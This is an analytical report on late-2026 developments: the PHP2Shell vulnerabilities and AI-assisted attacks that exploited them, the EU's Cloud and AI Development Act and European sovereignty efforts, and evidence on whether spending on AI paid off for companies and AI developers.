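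However, at least one attacker was active before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy machines, recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. Whittaker says skilled attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Better procedures might prevent such a theft. But if the attackers found the flaws themselves, the defenders' head start on these flaws lasted at most 67 days, however well everyone kept the secret.

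### Attacks recorded by the end of October

Attackers tried to exploit the flaws on a large scale once the patches were out. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reported millions of attempts by 22 October. A day later, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, reported that the attackers had "limited success".

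By the morning of 26 October, decoys run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. The busiest hour up to then was that morning. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 171 of the addresses were sending attack code, not just probing.

Very few of the attempts are known to have worked by then. Adel Karimi, of the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 takeovers of decoys that he had made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said that "reliable, indiscriminate exploitation" was not happening.

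Defenders may have had a much better exploit than attackers did. Dan Guido, the head of Trail of Bits, described his firm's unpublished version as "production-grade", meaning it worked against ordinary servers under normal load. Such an advantage would be a direct example of the head start that staggered release is supposed to provide. But outsiders could not test the firm's exploit, and attackers who had a reliable one would also have kept quiet about it.

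The situation changed within three days. On 29 October, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group that had compromised servers affiliated with the US government. The group had adapted its attack to a particular make of firewall, a device that filters network traffic, and combined it with a second flaw to gain full control.

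The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported 25 compromised servers and described the attack code as AI-assisted. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, also described the campaign as AI-enabled. The campaign is the best evidence from the second half of 2026 that attackers were using AI to exploit newly published flaws. But the coverage seems to rely mostly on the account of Dream, which sells security services. How much the AI contributed is also unclear, since a group able to combine two flaws on a specialised device probably had considerable skill of its own.

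The firewalls appear to have been running outdated software (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*). By contrast, no WordPress site was known to have been compromised by 30 October, although more than 22.6 million systems visible on the internet were potentially affected (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). A system can contain the flaw and still be very hard to attack.

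The US government gave its agencies until 29 October to install the patches. An agency that installed them on the last day would have been exposed for 12 days after the first known attempt.

### The second round of patches and the December postmortem

Two days after the October patches came out, somebody disclosed another critical PHP flaw. PHP's developers did not announce a fix until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Attackers could therefore read about the flaw for 27 days while website owners had no official patch to install.

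The November release covered seven critical flaws. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one existed because the October repair had been incomplete. People who had updated within hours in October had to update again four weeks later. PHP's developers had spent ten weeks on a difficult repair and finished it under pressure from a leak, so an imperfect result isn't surprising. But it means the date of the first patch can be a misleading guide to how long the danger lasted.

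On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October", as people had begun to call the month, had been a real emergency or an overreaction to flaws that AI had discovered. The small number of known break-ins is only weak evidence of an overreaction, because the patches, the early distribution to hosts and the temporary closures were all meant to keep that number small. Successful intruders also try to stay hidden, so some victims may not have known by December that they had been broken into. The flaws were difficult to exploit, and Whittaker concluded, "We got lucky."

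The evidence fits DeSantis's short-term worry better than the worst fears of October. Attackers reached the flaws before the public had a patch, and one group used them for a serious intrusion, but they did not take over millions of websites. Testing his long-term forecast will take years of data, including some sign that old software is running out of serious flaws. The discovery of seven more in PHP within a month suggests that this isn't happening yet, though patching them reduces the number attackers can use.

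### Who should have the strongest models

Staggered release puts defenders without early access at a disadvantage. Ignazio Angeloni, an economist writing for Bocconi University's policy institute, argued in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* (2026) that nothing reveals a system's weaknesses better than a hacker, human or software, so banks need access to the models that threaten them. Only one bank, JPMorgan, was among the first organisations to get Mythos Preview. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had complained that British banks had to do without it. EU bodies waited longer still, and ENISA did not have Mythos 5 until September.

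Angeloni also accepted the main opposing argument, that wider circulation makes a model more likely to reach the wrong hands. The Mexican case shows how quickly a determined user can defeat a public model's safeguards. The PHP leak points to a different risk, that of accidents. Companies that work on security accidentally caused two of the known slips, and each additional participant could make a similar mistake.

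He proposed that the European Central Bank lead joint tests and that banks share what they learn. That would spread much of the benefit without giving every bank the model. Open-source projects were already doing something similar. In The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), an engineer with access to restricted "Cyber" models describes using them to reproduce suspected flaws for other projects, whose maintainers then decided which were real. In this way, one person's access can help many projects and the people who use their software.

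How much a firm loses without access to Mythos 5 depends on what software it runs. A small shop with a standard WordPress site has little use for the model, but it needs a host that installs patches quickly. A hospital whose own staff wrote its booking system is in a worse position, because nobody else will search that code for flaws. Banks with decades of their own software have the same problem, so they have a stronger case for access than most small firms.

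Restrictions probably most hinder the mid-level groups that CSIS expects to gain from AI. A state-backed group can often manage without the best commercial model, as the October intrusion may illustrate. Foreign agencies that defend against state-backed groups therefore have a good claim to early access, and giving it to a few dozen vetted agencies adds much less risk than opening the models to everyone.

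Access also does little for a project that has nobody to use it. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation told Reuters in October that bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same. The Foundation had hired two people for security work since July. It says several developers could not have worked full time on the October repair without its funding.

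## What Europe did to reduce its dependence, June to December 2026

The European Commission proposed its main measures against technological dependence on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order that took Anthropic's models offline. After the order, ministers and companies made further promises at VivaTech. Most of these were small or will take years to carry out. In mid-November, the Commission's central proposal was still going through Parliament.

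### The package of 3 June

Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes a package of two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and a revised Chips Act, plus a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in the energy system.

The revised Chips Act would promote investment in advanced semiconductors and connect chipmakers with European customers. It would also make it easier for the EU to invest directly in multi-country chip projects, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

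The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) covers data centres, research and public purchasing. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity, within five to seven years according to its introduction but by 2030 according to its financial statement. Tripling Europe's 2024 capacity of about 16 gigawatts would give it about 48, as much as the United States had that year.

To speed up construction, governments would designate "acceleration zones" and complete the planning and environmental assessments for each whole zone in advance. Companies applying to build there would get a permit decision within 12 months of submitting a complete application. The zones don't fix the longest delay, the wait of seven years or more for a grid connection. The Commission deals with that mainly in a separate package.

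The Commission could also designate a data centre as a "strategic project" if it met two of five criteria, such as supporting hospitals, stabilising the electricity grid, or using chips designed or made in the EU. None of the criteria depends on who owns the site. An American company's data centre could apparently qualify by being very efficient and in a region short of computing power, even if all its chips came from Nvidia.

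CADA sets eight research "grand challenges", including new frontier models, AI servers that run on European chips, and software for managing large numbers of AI agents. The Commission would give selected frontier projects priority when it allocates public AI computing power.

### Four levels of sovereignty

The most original part of CADA is a scale for rating cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out four "Union assurance levels", each stricter than the one below.

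| Level | Main conditions | Could an American company's European subsidiary qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, equipment and customer data are in the EU; the company assesses itself | Yes |
| 2 | Staff and technical support are also in the EU; an independent auditor checks safeguards against foreign access and disruption | Yes, if it has the safeguards |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign control of the company | Only if the Commission approves its home country |
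| 4 | No foreign control of the company or of how its software develops | No |

The levels cover software but not hardware, so a cloud company could reach level 4 with a data centre full of Nvidia chips. This is probably unavoidable, since almost nobody could offer AI services at that level if it ruled out foreign chips. But even the highest rating does not measure Europe's dependence on imported chips.

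At level 3, the Commission could make exceptions for companies from countries that meet six conditions. Two of these are that the country has no measures to make a cloud company interrupt its service, and none to impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies and services". The Commission wrote this before 12 June, but the order against Anthropic's models very closely matches what the second of these conditions rules out. The United States seems unlikely to qualify while its government claims that power. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with which the Commission discussed its plans, seem more likely to qualify, though they would also have to meet the conditions on data protection and open markets.

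The scale does little to prevent a shutdown like the one on 12 June. A ministry that used an American model through a level 1 service would still lose the model if its developer had to withdraw it. Levels 2 and 3 require cloud companies to have a documented plan for replacing foreign software if another country restricts it. The plan can't keep the model running, but it could shorten the interruption, which is close to what Wildberger meant by being able to act. CADA sets no separate minimum level for AI models that a public body buys without a cloud service.

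### How public bodies would choose a level

Each government would have to assess which public activities help preserve public order in areas such as defence, justice, policing and essential services. It would then decide whether each of those activities needs level 2, 3 or 4, and the Commission could overrule a choice it considered inadequate. All other public activities would need only level 1. Private companies could choose to make similar assessments, and the Commission could later make these mandatory in especially critical industries.

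The rules would take effect slowly. If CADA enters into force on 1 January 2028, governments would have until 1 January 2029 to finish their first assessments. A ministry that then had to change its cloud provider would have up to 12 more months, so it could still be using its old provider at the end of 2029, three and a half years after VivaTech.

Public bodies could ignore the minimum levels in three situations: when no recognised service meets the need, when a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable offers, or when compliance would come at a "disproportionate cost", a phrase the article on exceptions doesn't define. Capgemini's Karine Brunet had said that European cloud services can cost up to 40% more. If officials treat such a premium as disproportionate, the exception could cover many of the purchases that the law is supposed to change.

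CADA also contains a mild form of the "European preference" that President Macron had called for. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to give bidders some credit for contributing to European technology, for example by using European software or chips. This credit must be "ancillary and not decisive".

A hypothetical tender shows how little that might change. A city awards up to 60 points for price, 35 for quality and 5 for the European contribution. The cheapest bidder gets all 60 price points and the others get proportionally fewer. An American company bids €1 million and a European one bids €1.4 million for the same quality. The European company gets about 43 points for price, so it loses by about 12 even with all five extra points. It would win only if its price were less than about 9% above the American company's.

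Two other measures could help European suppliers more. Governments would have to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI purchasing to innovative small and medium-sized companies, although this is an objective rather than a quota. The Commission could also buy cloud services and AI on behalf of several countries. Moës had recommended that governments negotiate together, because a large customer can ask for better terms. Small European cloud companies may gain less from joint purchasing if the contracts are too big for them to fulfil.

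### Whether the law would change who gets the contracts

Critics disagree about whether CADA goes too far or not far enough. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), a report for the think tank Open Future, argues that CADA is "likely to preserve the status quo". Its main objection is that the public order test is too narrow. A town's library catalogue would be unlikely to pass, so the town would need only a level 1 service, which it could buy from an American company with a subsidiary and a data centre in the EU.

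Irion also objects that the Commission describes dependence as a matter of sovereignty but regulates it as a matter of information security. The criticism is fair, because CADA's risk assessments look at data, foreign access and service disruption but don't have to consider prices. If every school in a country used the same American office software, a sudden price rise could be a serious problem even though nobody's security was at risk.

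European cloud companies were more positive. In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), their trade association, CISPE, welcomed the definitions at level 3 and above but wanted the Commission to close loopholes for subcontractors. Most of the conditions on subcontractors apply only to companies that contract directly with the cloud provider, so a subcontractor's own supplier could escape them. The rules on technical support, however, extend further down the chain. CISPE also asked Europe to "back its own with real action", and its members would gain from any resulting contracts.

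On the day of the proposal, Szczepanski (2026) pointed out in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* that the Commission never defines the term, and reported that American technology companies were already critical of the proposal. The missing definition matters less than the headline suggests. Speakers at VivaTech had plenty of definitions and couldn't agree on one, but an auditor doesn't need a definition to check whether a company's support staff work in the EU.

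Critics outside the EU say the law discriminates. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about market access. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes CADA as a risk-based approach to purchasing, not an exclusion of foreign companies. That is accurate for the first two levels. But the critics' objection has some basis at level 4, where a foreign-controlled company can't qualify however good its safeguards are. Governments have good reason to be strict about defence systems, but that justification weakens as they extend level 4 to other systems.

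The opposite worry is "sovereignty washing", since level 2 could give a foreign-controlled service an official certificate. The provider would have to show that its foreign owner can't read customers' data or interrupt the service. An auditor could check, for example, that only staff in Europe hold the encryption keys, but it would be much harder to check how the owner would react to a letter from Washington threatening criminal charges. The French AI and Digital Council had made the same point about American companies' guarantees.

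### Cost, duplication and demand

The European Commission accepts that CADA would impose costs on public authorities, data-centre operators and cloud companies. It expects authorities to recover their costs through cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing. That saving is plausible where several authorities buy together, but less so for a single agency that has to leave a cheap American service, retrain its staff and rewrite its software within a year.

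Duplication is a more obvious problem. By June, the Commission had launched 92 AI initiatives since former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, according to The Innovator. CADA would add its own research programme and require each of the 27 member states to write a cloud and AI strategy. France and Germany were setting up a separate initiative on frontier models. Several teams can sensibly try different research approaches, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power that splitting the available machines among them could leave every team with too few.

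The think tank interface had argued that Europe lacks customers for new data centres more than it lacks data centres. One of CADA's research goals, to raise the average use of servers in European data centres "towards 50%", gives this some support, because it implies that more than half of their capacity is now idle on average. Europe may still lack computing power for AI, since companies keep spare servers for busy hours and an idle machine that hosts websites can't do the work of an Nvidia GPU. But using existing servers better would cost less than building new ones, and CADA's voluntary "EuroCloud Federation" would let public bodies share their spare capacity.

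Supporters of the law can reply that public purchasing is meant to create the missing demand. An earlier French programme, launched in 2023 to get large companies to buy from French technology firms, gives some idea of what this can achieve. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, said at VivaTech that it had led to more than €2 billion in contracts. That is a useful amount for young companies, but it covers all kinds of technology over about three years, and some of those contracts would probably have been signed anyway.

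The EU also has laws that make it easier for customers to leave a cloud company, but the Commission admits that these laws don't create European alternatives. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether two cloud companies should face the stricter rules of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms. It had not applied those rules to any cloud service by June 2026.

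### Progress in Parliament and Council

CADA needs the agreement of both the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents national governments. The Parliament's publication *Cloud and AI Development Act* confirms that the two have equal powers over the text.

Parliament's political groups began by choosing negotiators. In July the Socialists and Democrats appointed the Italian Nicola Zingaretti (Magenta, *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*, 2026). The centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, scheduled a hearing on CADA and the new Chips Act (EPP Group, *Securing Europe's Digital and Industrial Future*, 2026). Parliament presented a report on CADA on 11 November (Euronews, *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA*, 2026). Members said the law should give Europe greater control over essential technologies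 and help its industry compete (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026).

A week later, Parliament's researchers still classed CADA as legislation in progress. In the Council, France and Germany had prepared a joint position by July. Their support will be influential, but other governments may be more reluctant to pay extra for cloud services when the suppliers that benefit are mostly French or German.

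### What France and Germany did together

Wildberger and Le Hénanff relaunched the Franco-German Forum for the Future at VivaTech on 17 June. France and Germany had created the Forum under a 2019 treaty and decided in August 2025 to devote it to digital policy. Its first two tasks are to produce a catalogue of "sovereign alternatives" for buyers of digital services and a common method for measuring what dependence costs businesses, according to the German digital ministry's page *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (BMDS, 2026).

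The ministry gave no deadline for either task, and it is unclear whether the catalogue had appeared by December. The catalogue could be useful even without funding, because an official who wants to replace an American video-conferencing tool may not know which European ones exist. But the ministers would have to decide what counts as sovereign, and a German video service that runs on Amazon's cloud would be a difficult case. CADA's levels could settle such cases, but only once the law applies.

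On 17 July the two governments met in the German town of Augustusburg. The declaration of the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to act independently while keeping markets open and cooperating with trusted partners. This definition is close to the one Wildberger gave at the fair, and it doesn't exclude American suppliers. The declaration's section on digital policy doesn't mention the catalogue.

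Its most ambitious item is the European Frontier AI initiative, which is meant to combine computing power, researchers and investment to develop frontier models. The governments said they would set up the organisations to run it "in the very short term" and expected a third country to join before the end of the summer. They did not name the country. They also gave no budget, so it is impossible to say whether the initiative could pay for even one competitive model. It would almost certainly have to train its models on American-designed chips.

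The two countries also agreed that their AI safety institutes would share knowledge and expertise. Sharing is cheaper than developing a model and could bring results sooner, because a government that can test models capable of hacking can better decide who should have them. The government still needs the developer's permission to test a closed model, as ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5 showed.

### The contracts announced at the fair

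Several customers said in June that they would leave American suppliers. The table shows which layer of the AI stack each main promise would change, along with other plans from the second half of the year.

| Plan | Layer | Announced size | Foreign parts that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVMH moves to Scaleway | Cloud | Not given | Chips, probably American |
| French domestic intelligence replaces Palantir with ChapsVision | Applications | Not given | Palantir's software until the change is complete |
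| Scaleway uses chips from VSORA with software from ZML | Chips and the software that runs models on them | First servers only | Manufacturing and memory, probably Asian |
| European Frontier AI initiative | Models | Not given | Chips, probably American |
| Extra French state funding for AI | Several | €655 million | Depends on the project |
| Mistral's September funding round | Models and computing power | €3 billion | Chips from Nvidia |
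| Mistral's planned AI Campus | Data centres | €30–50 billion | Chips, probably from Nvidia; American and Emirati investors |

LVMH announced its move to Scaleway at a press conference during the fair. Its head of IT, Franck Le Moal, said that control over data and technology was a strategic priority. The Innovator reported that a French newspaper, an insurance company and a large hospital had also switched. These are real customers with sensitive data, so their decisions are better evidence of a change in attitude than a survey. But LVMH didn't say in the announcement how much of its computing would move, so the switch could cover only its customer records, for example, and leave everything else with an American provider.

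The French intelligence agency, the DGSI, will take much longer to replace Palantir's software, which it has used for about ten years. After the plan to phase it out was announced, Palantir said its contract, renewed in December 2025 for three years, remained "fully in force", Maddyness reported on 17 June. The contract would therefore run until about December 2028, and the government gave no timetable for the change. The agency can't stop its investigations while it moves its data, so it will probably use and pay for both systems for a time.

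ChapsVision makes ArgonOS, software for collecting and analysing data. Germany's domestic intelligence service has reportedly chosen the company too, which suggests that its product is good enough for demanding customers. The change would reduce France's exposure to decisions in Washington, but it wouldn't answer civil-liberties groups' objections to this kind of software, because a French program can be used for excessive surveillance as easily as an American one.

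The partnership between Scaleway, VSORA and ZML is the only one of these plans that tries to replace American chips. VSORA's chips are for inference, which means running a finished model, and Scaleway promised to test the first servers with real workloads. ZML supplies open-source software that can run models on different makers' chips. This may be the more important contribution, because it could make Nvidia's customers less dependent on its CUDA software. If a hospital's AI service ran on ZML's software, the hospital could change chips without rewriting the service.

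The partners called their agreement "the first concrete link" in a European AI supply chain, but they had no servers in operation when they announced it and didn't say how many Scaleway would buy. Mistral would also still depend on Nvidia to train new models, because the partners' chips are for inference.

### Mistral and the scale of European building

Mistral had the best second half of 2026 of any European AI company, at least financially. Its valuation rose by more than three-quarters in the year to September. Its models were far behind the best in June. Mistral has since replaced the one that scored half as much as Claude Fable 5, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models, so the gap may not have narrowed.

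The rise in value despite this gap suggests investors expect customers to pay for control as well as quality. A French ministry may find a weaker model good enough for drafting letters or searching files if it can run the model on its own machines.

European cloud companies had not made a comparable advance. In its June proposal, the European Commission still put their market share at 15%. They would have to win about €610 million of yearly revenue from foreign competitors to gain one percentage point in a market the size of 2024's. A few well-known customers like LVMH can persuade others to follow, but they can't move the share much by themselves.

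American companies are also building in Europe, and their spending far exceeds the new European funding. Mistral's funding round and the extra French state funding total about €3.7 billion. The large American cloud companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, so they spend €3.7 billion in roughly five weeks. Mistral's AI Campus would be on their scale, since the €30–50 billion planned for it equals 9 to 15 months of their European investment, but it still has to be financed and connected to the grid.

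## Whether AI spending paid off, July to December 2026

Companies that use AI were no more likely to report a profit from it in 2026 than in 2025, although most of the people surveyed said AI made them more productive. Companies that sell AI increased their revenue faster than most forecasters had expected, but their costs also rose quickly. There was still no sign of a large effect on any economy as a whole.

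### What companies that use AI reported

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 37% of respondents thought AI had added something to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. The share reporting a large effect, at least 5% of operating profit, stayed at about 6%. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond trials to wide use rose from 38% to 44%.

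A change in the sample probably doesn't explain the flat result, because the 552 people who answered the survey in both years showed the same pattern. The timing matters more, because the results McKinsey published in August describe companies just before VivaTech. It collected the answers between 4 May and 8 June.

Eight in ten of those who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive. Answers to the question about profit may also have left out some savings. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build the same thing with AI coding agents. A company that avoids buying a €50,000 licence this way is better off, but its accounts don't record the avoided purchase.

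Among the 6% reporting a large effect, nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned how they do some of their work, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey presents this as a lesson for everyone else, and it may be one. But the 6% are 92 people who estimated their own results, and a company already doing well with AI has more reason to reorganise around it.

American employees give a similar account. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the polling company's summary of its workplace surveys, reports that in August 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. In May, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

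A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's survey, the share is nearly nine in ten. The figures differ mainly because the Census Bureau counts every business equally, whatever its size, and most businesses are small. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue.

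The Bpifrance survey of mid-sized French companies had already found in June that most used generative AI but few had gained from it.

### Programmers who doubled their output

Programming is a good place to look for a return, because programmers adopted AI agents early and their tools record every change they make. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He measured this by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting.

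*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company during those months, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started, and the gain grew with use. The researchers' main estimate is that output at the April 2026 level of use was 1.46 times the earlier output.

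The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only 14% to 18%, which could be due to chance. He and his colleagues think those methods understate AI's effect, because they count much of the steep rise in early 2026 as an effect of the date rather than of AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes later reversed did not rise.

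Reviewing was the hard part, because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. As it let AI do more of the reviewing, the share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. This makes the steady reversal rate less reassuring, since people can't reverse a mistake they haven't noticed.

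The company also had no limit on AI spending and a lot of recent code, where the gains were largest. In its older code, the gain was small and could have been due to chance. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

### Why releases rose much less

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when AI was less common. They estimated the tools' effect at each stage of making software. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

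| Stage | Output with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

These results are compatible with those from the software company. At the company, He and colleagues counted pull requests, which also more than doubled on GitHub. They did not measure what the extra changes were worth to customers. Demirer and colleagues followed the work through to release, where the gain was only 30%.

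Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still have to do between writing code and publishing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how strong this limit is:

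finished work = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and review both start at 1, so finished work is also 1. If AI raises code to 2.8 and review stays the same, finished work rises to just 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. With code at 2.8 and review capacity doubled, finished work reaches 2.27. The software company avoided part of this limit by handing reviews to AI, which may be why its output could double.

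Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, so they can't show whether the McKinsey respondents who stopped buying software made a good decision.

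### What OpenAI and Anthropic earned

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of December.

The results for July to September are more complete because they include costs. OpenAI's revenue figures come from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and its loss figure comes from GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from its amended share prospectus, which Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

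| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | About $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $2.09 | $1.03 |

Anthropic's numbers are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic filed them with the US securities regulator, while OpenAI's revenue figure comes from a person familiar with what the company told investors.

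Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It blames the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than power under its long-term ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts this bill at $5 billion. Matching employees' donations to charity added another $2 billion in non-cash costs. Without the donation charges and pay in shares, Anthropic's profit margin was 15%, down from 19%.

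Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of how the business performed because most of it came from notes that investors can convert into shares. As the company becomes more valuable, accounting rules require it to record a larger liability to the noteholders, even though it pays them nothing extra at the time.

Growth also slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, about three times its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two flat months don't establish a trend, but OpenAI's costs would make a long pause in growth hard to sustain.

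### How much revenue the data centres need

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together, they planned to spend as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Plans had grown since the spring, when The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) put the total for five large cloud companies at just over $650 billion.

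Data centres can earn money for years, so comparing $740 billion directly with $100 billion in revenue would be misleading. Spreading the cost over their useful life gives a fairer comparison.

If everything the four companies buy in 2026 lasts six years, the cost is about $123 billion a year. If 60 cents of every dollar customers pay for AI is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, the companies would need about $206 billion of AI revenue a year for six years to recover their 2026 spending. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

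| Useful life | Yearly cost | Revenue needed if 60 cents per dollar remain | Revenue needed if 40 cents remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $185 billion | $308 billion | $463 billion |
| 6 years | $123 billion | $206 billion | $308 billion |
| 10 years | $74 billion | $123 billion | $185 billion |

At $206 billion, investors only break even. An 8% yearly return would require about $267 billion. Breaking even on the data centres of 2025 takes another $114 billion a year on the original assumptions, and those of 2027 will add more.

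OpenAI and Anthropic earned $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. This is about half of the $206 billion, but the comparison is rough. The four companies also spend money on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and they earn money from AI without OpenAI or Anthropic, such as through better-targeted advertising. Their cloud businesses were growing quickly in early 2026, with Google's up 63% and Amazon's up 28%, though not all of that growth came from AI.

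The comparison is also too generous because the cloud companies receive only what OpenAI and Anthropic spend with them on computing. The two had combined costs of about $38 billion in the third quarter, but that includes salaries and non-cash charges, and they also use other suppliers.

Their customers' payments covered about 70% of those costs, so investors or earlier savings had to cover much of the rest. At OpenAI, customers covered less than half. These shortfalls partly support LeCun's remark at VivaTech that investors fund most people's use of AI, but the costs include developing future models as well as running current ones.

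The useful life of the equipment may be the most important unknown. If new chips make today's chips uneconomic after four years instead of six, the annual revenue needed rises by half. Buildings and grid connections can last for decades, so the useful life has to be averaged across all the assets, and nobody outside the companies can calculate that average well.

### Cash and debt

Building on this scale has used more cash than some of these very profitable companies bring in. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that by October Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, which is the money left from running a business after it has paid for buildings and equipment.

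A company can report a profit while its free cash flow is negative. Suppose it collects $150 billion more than it pays in running costs in a year, and spends $160 billion on data centres that will last ten years. Its free cash flow is minus $10 billion. But it spreads the cost of the data centres over ten years in its accounts, so it deducts only $16 billion in the first year and still reports a large profit.

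Companies can cover such a gap from savings or by borrowing. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will sell over $305 billion of bonds to finance AI in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. If chipmakers and data-centre operators are included, the AI industry is borrowing more than the British government.

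Bonds are the visible part of what cloud companies owe. A cloud company can also have a separate company build a data centre with borrowed money, and promise to rent it for many years. The other company owes the loan, but the cloud company still owes the rent if its customers leave. The Bank estimates that the large cloud companies' debts and commitments of this kind exceed $4 trillion.

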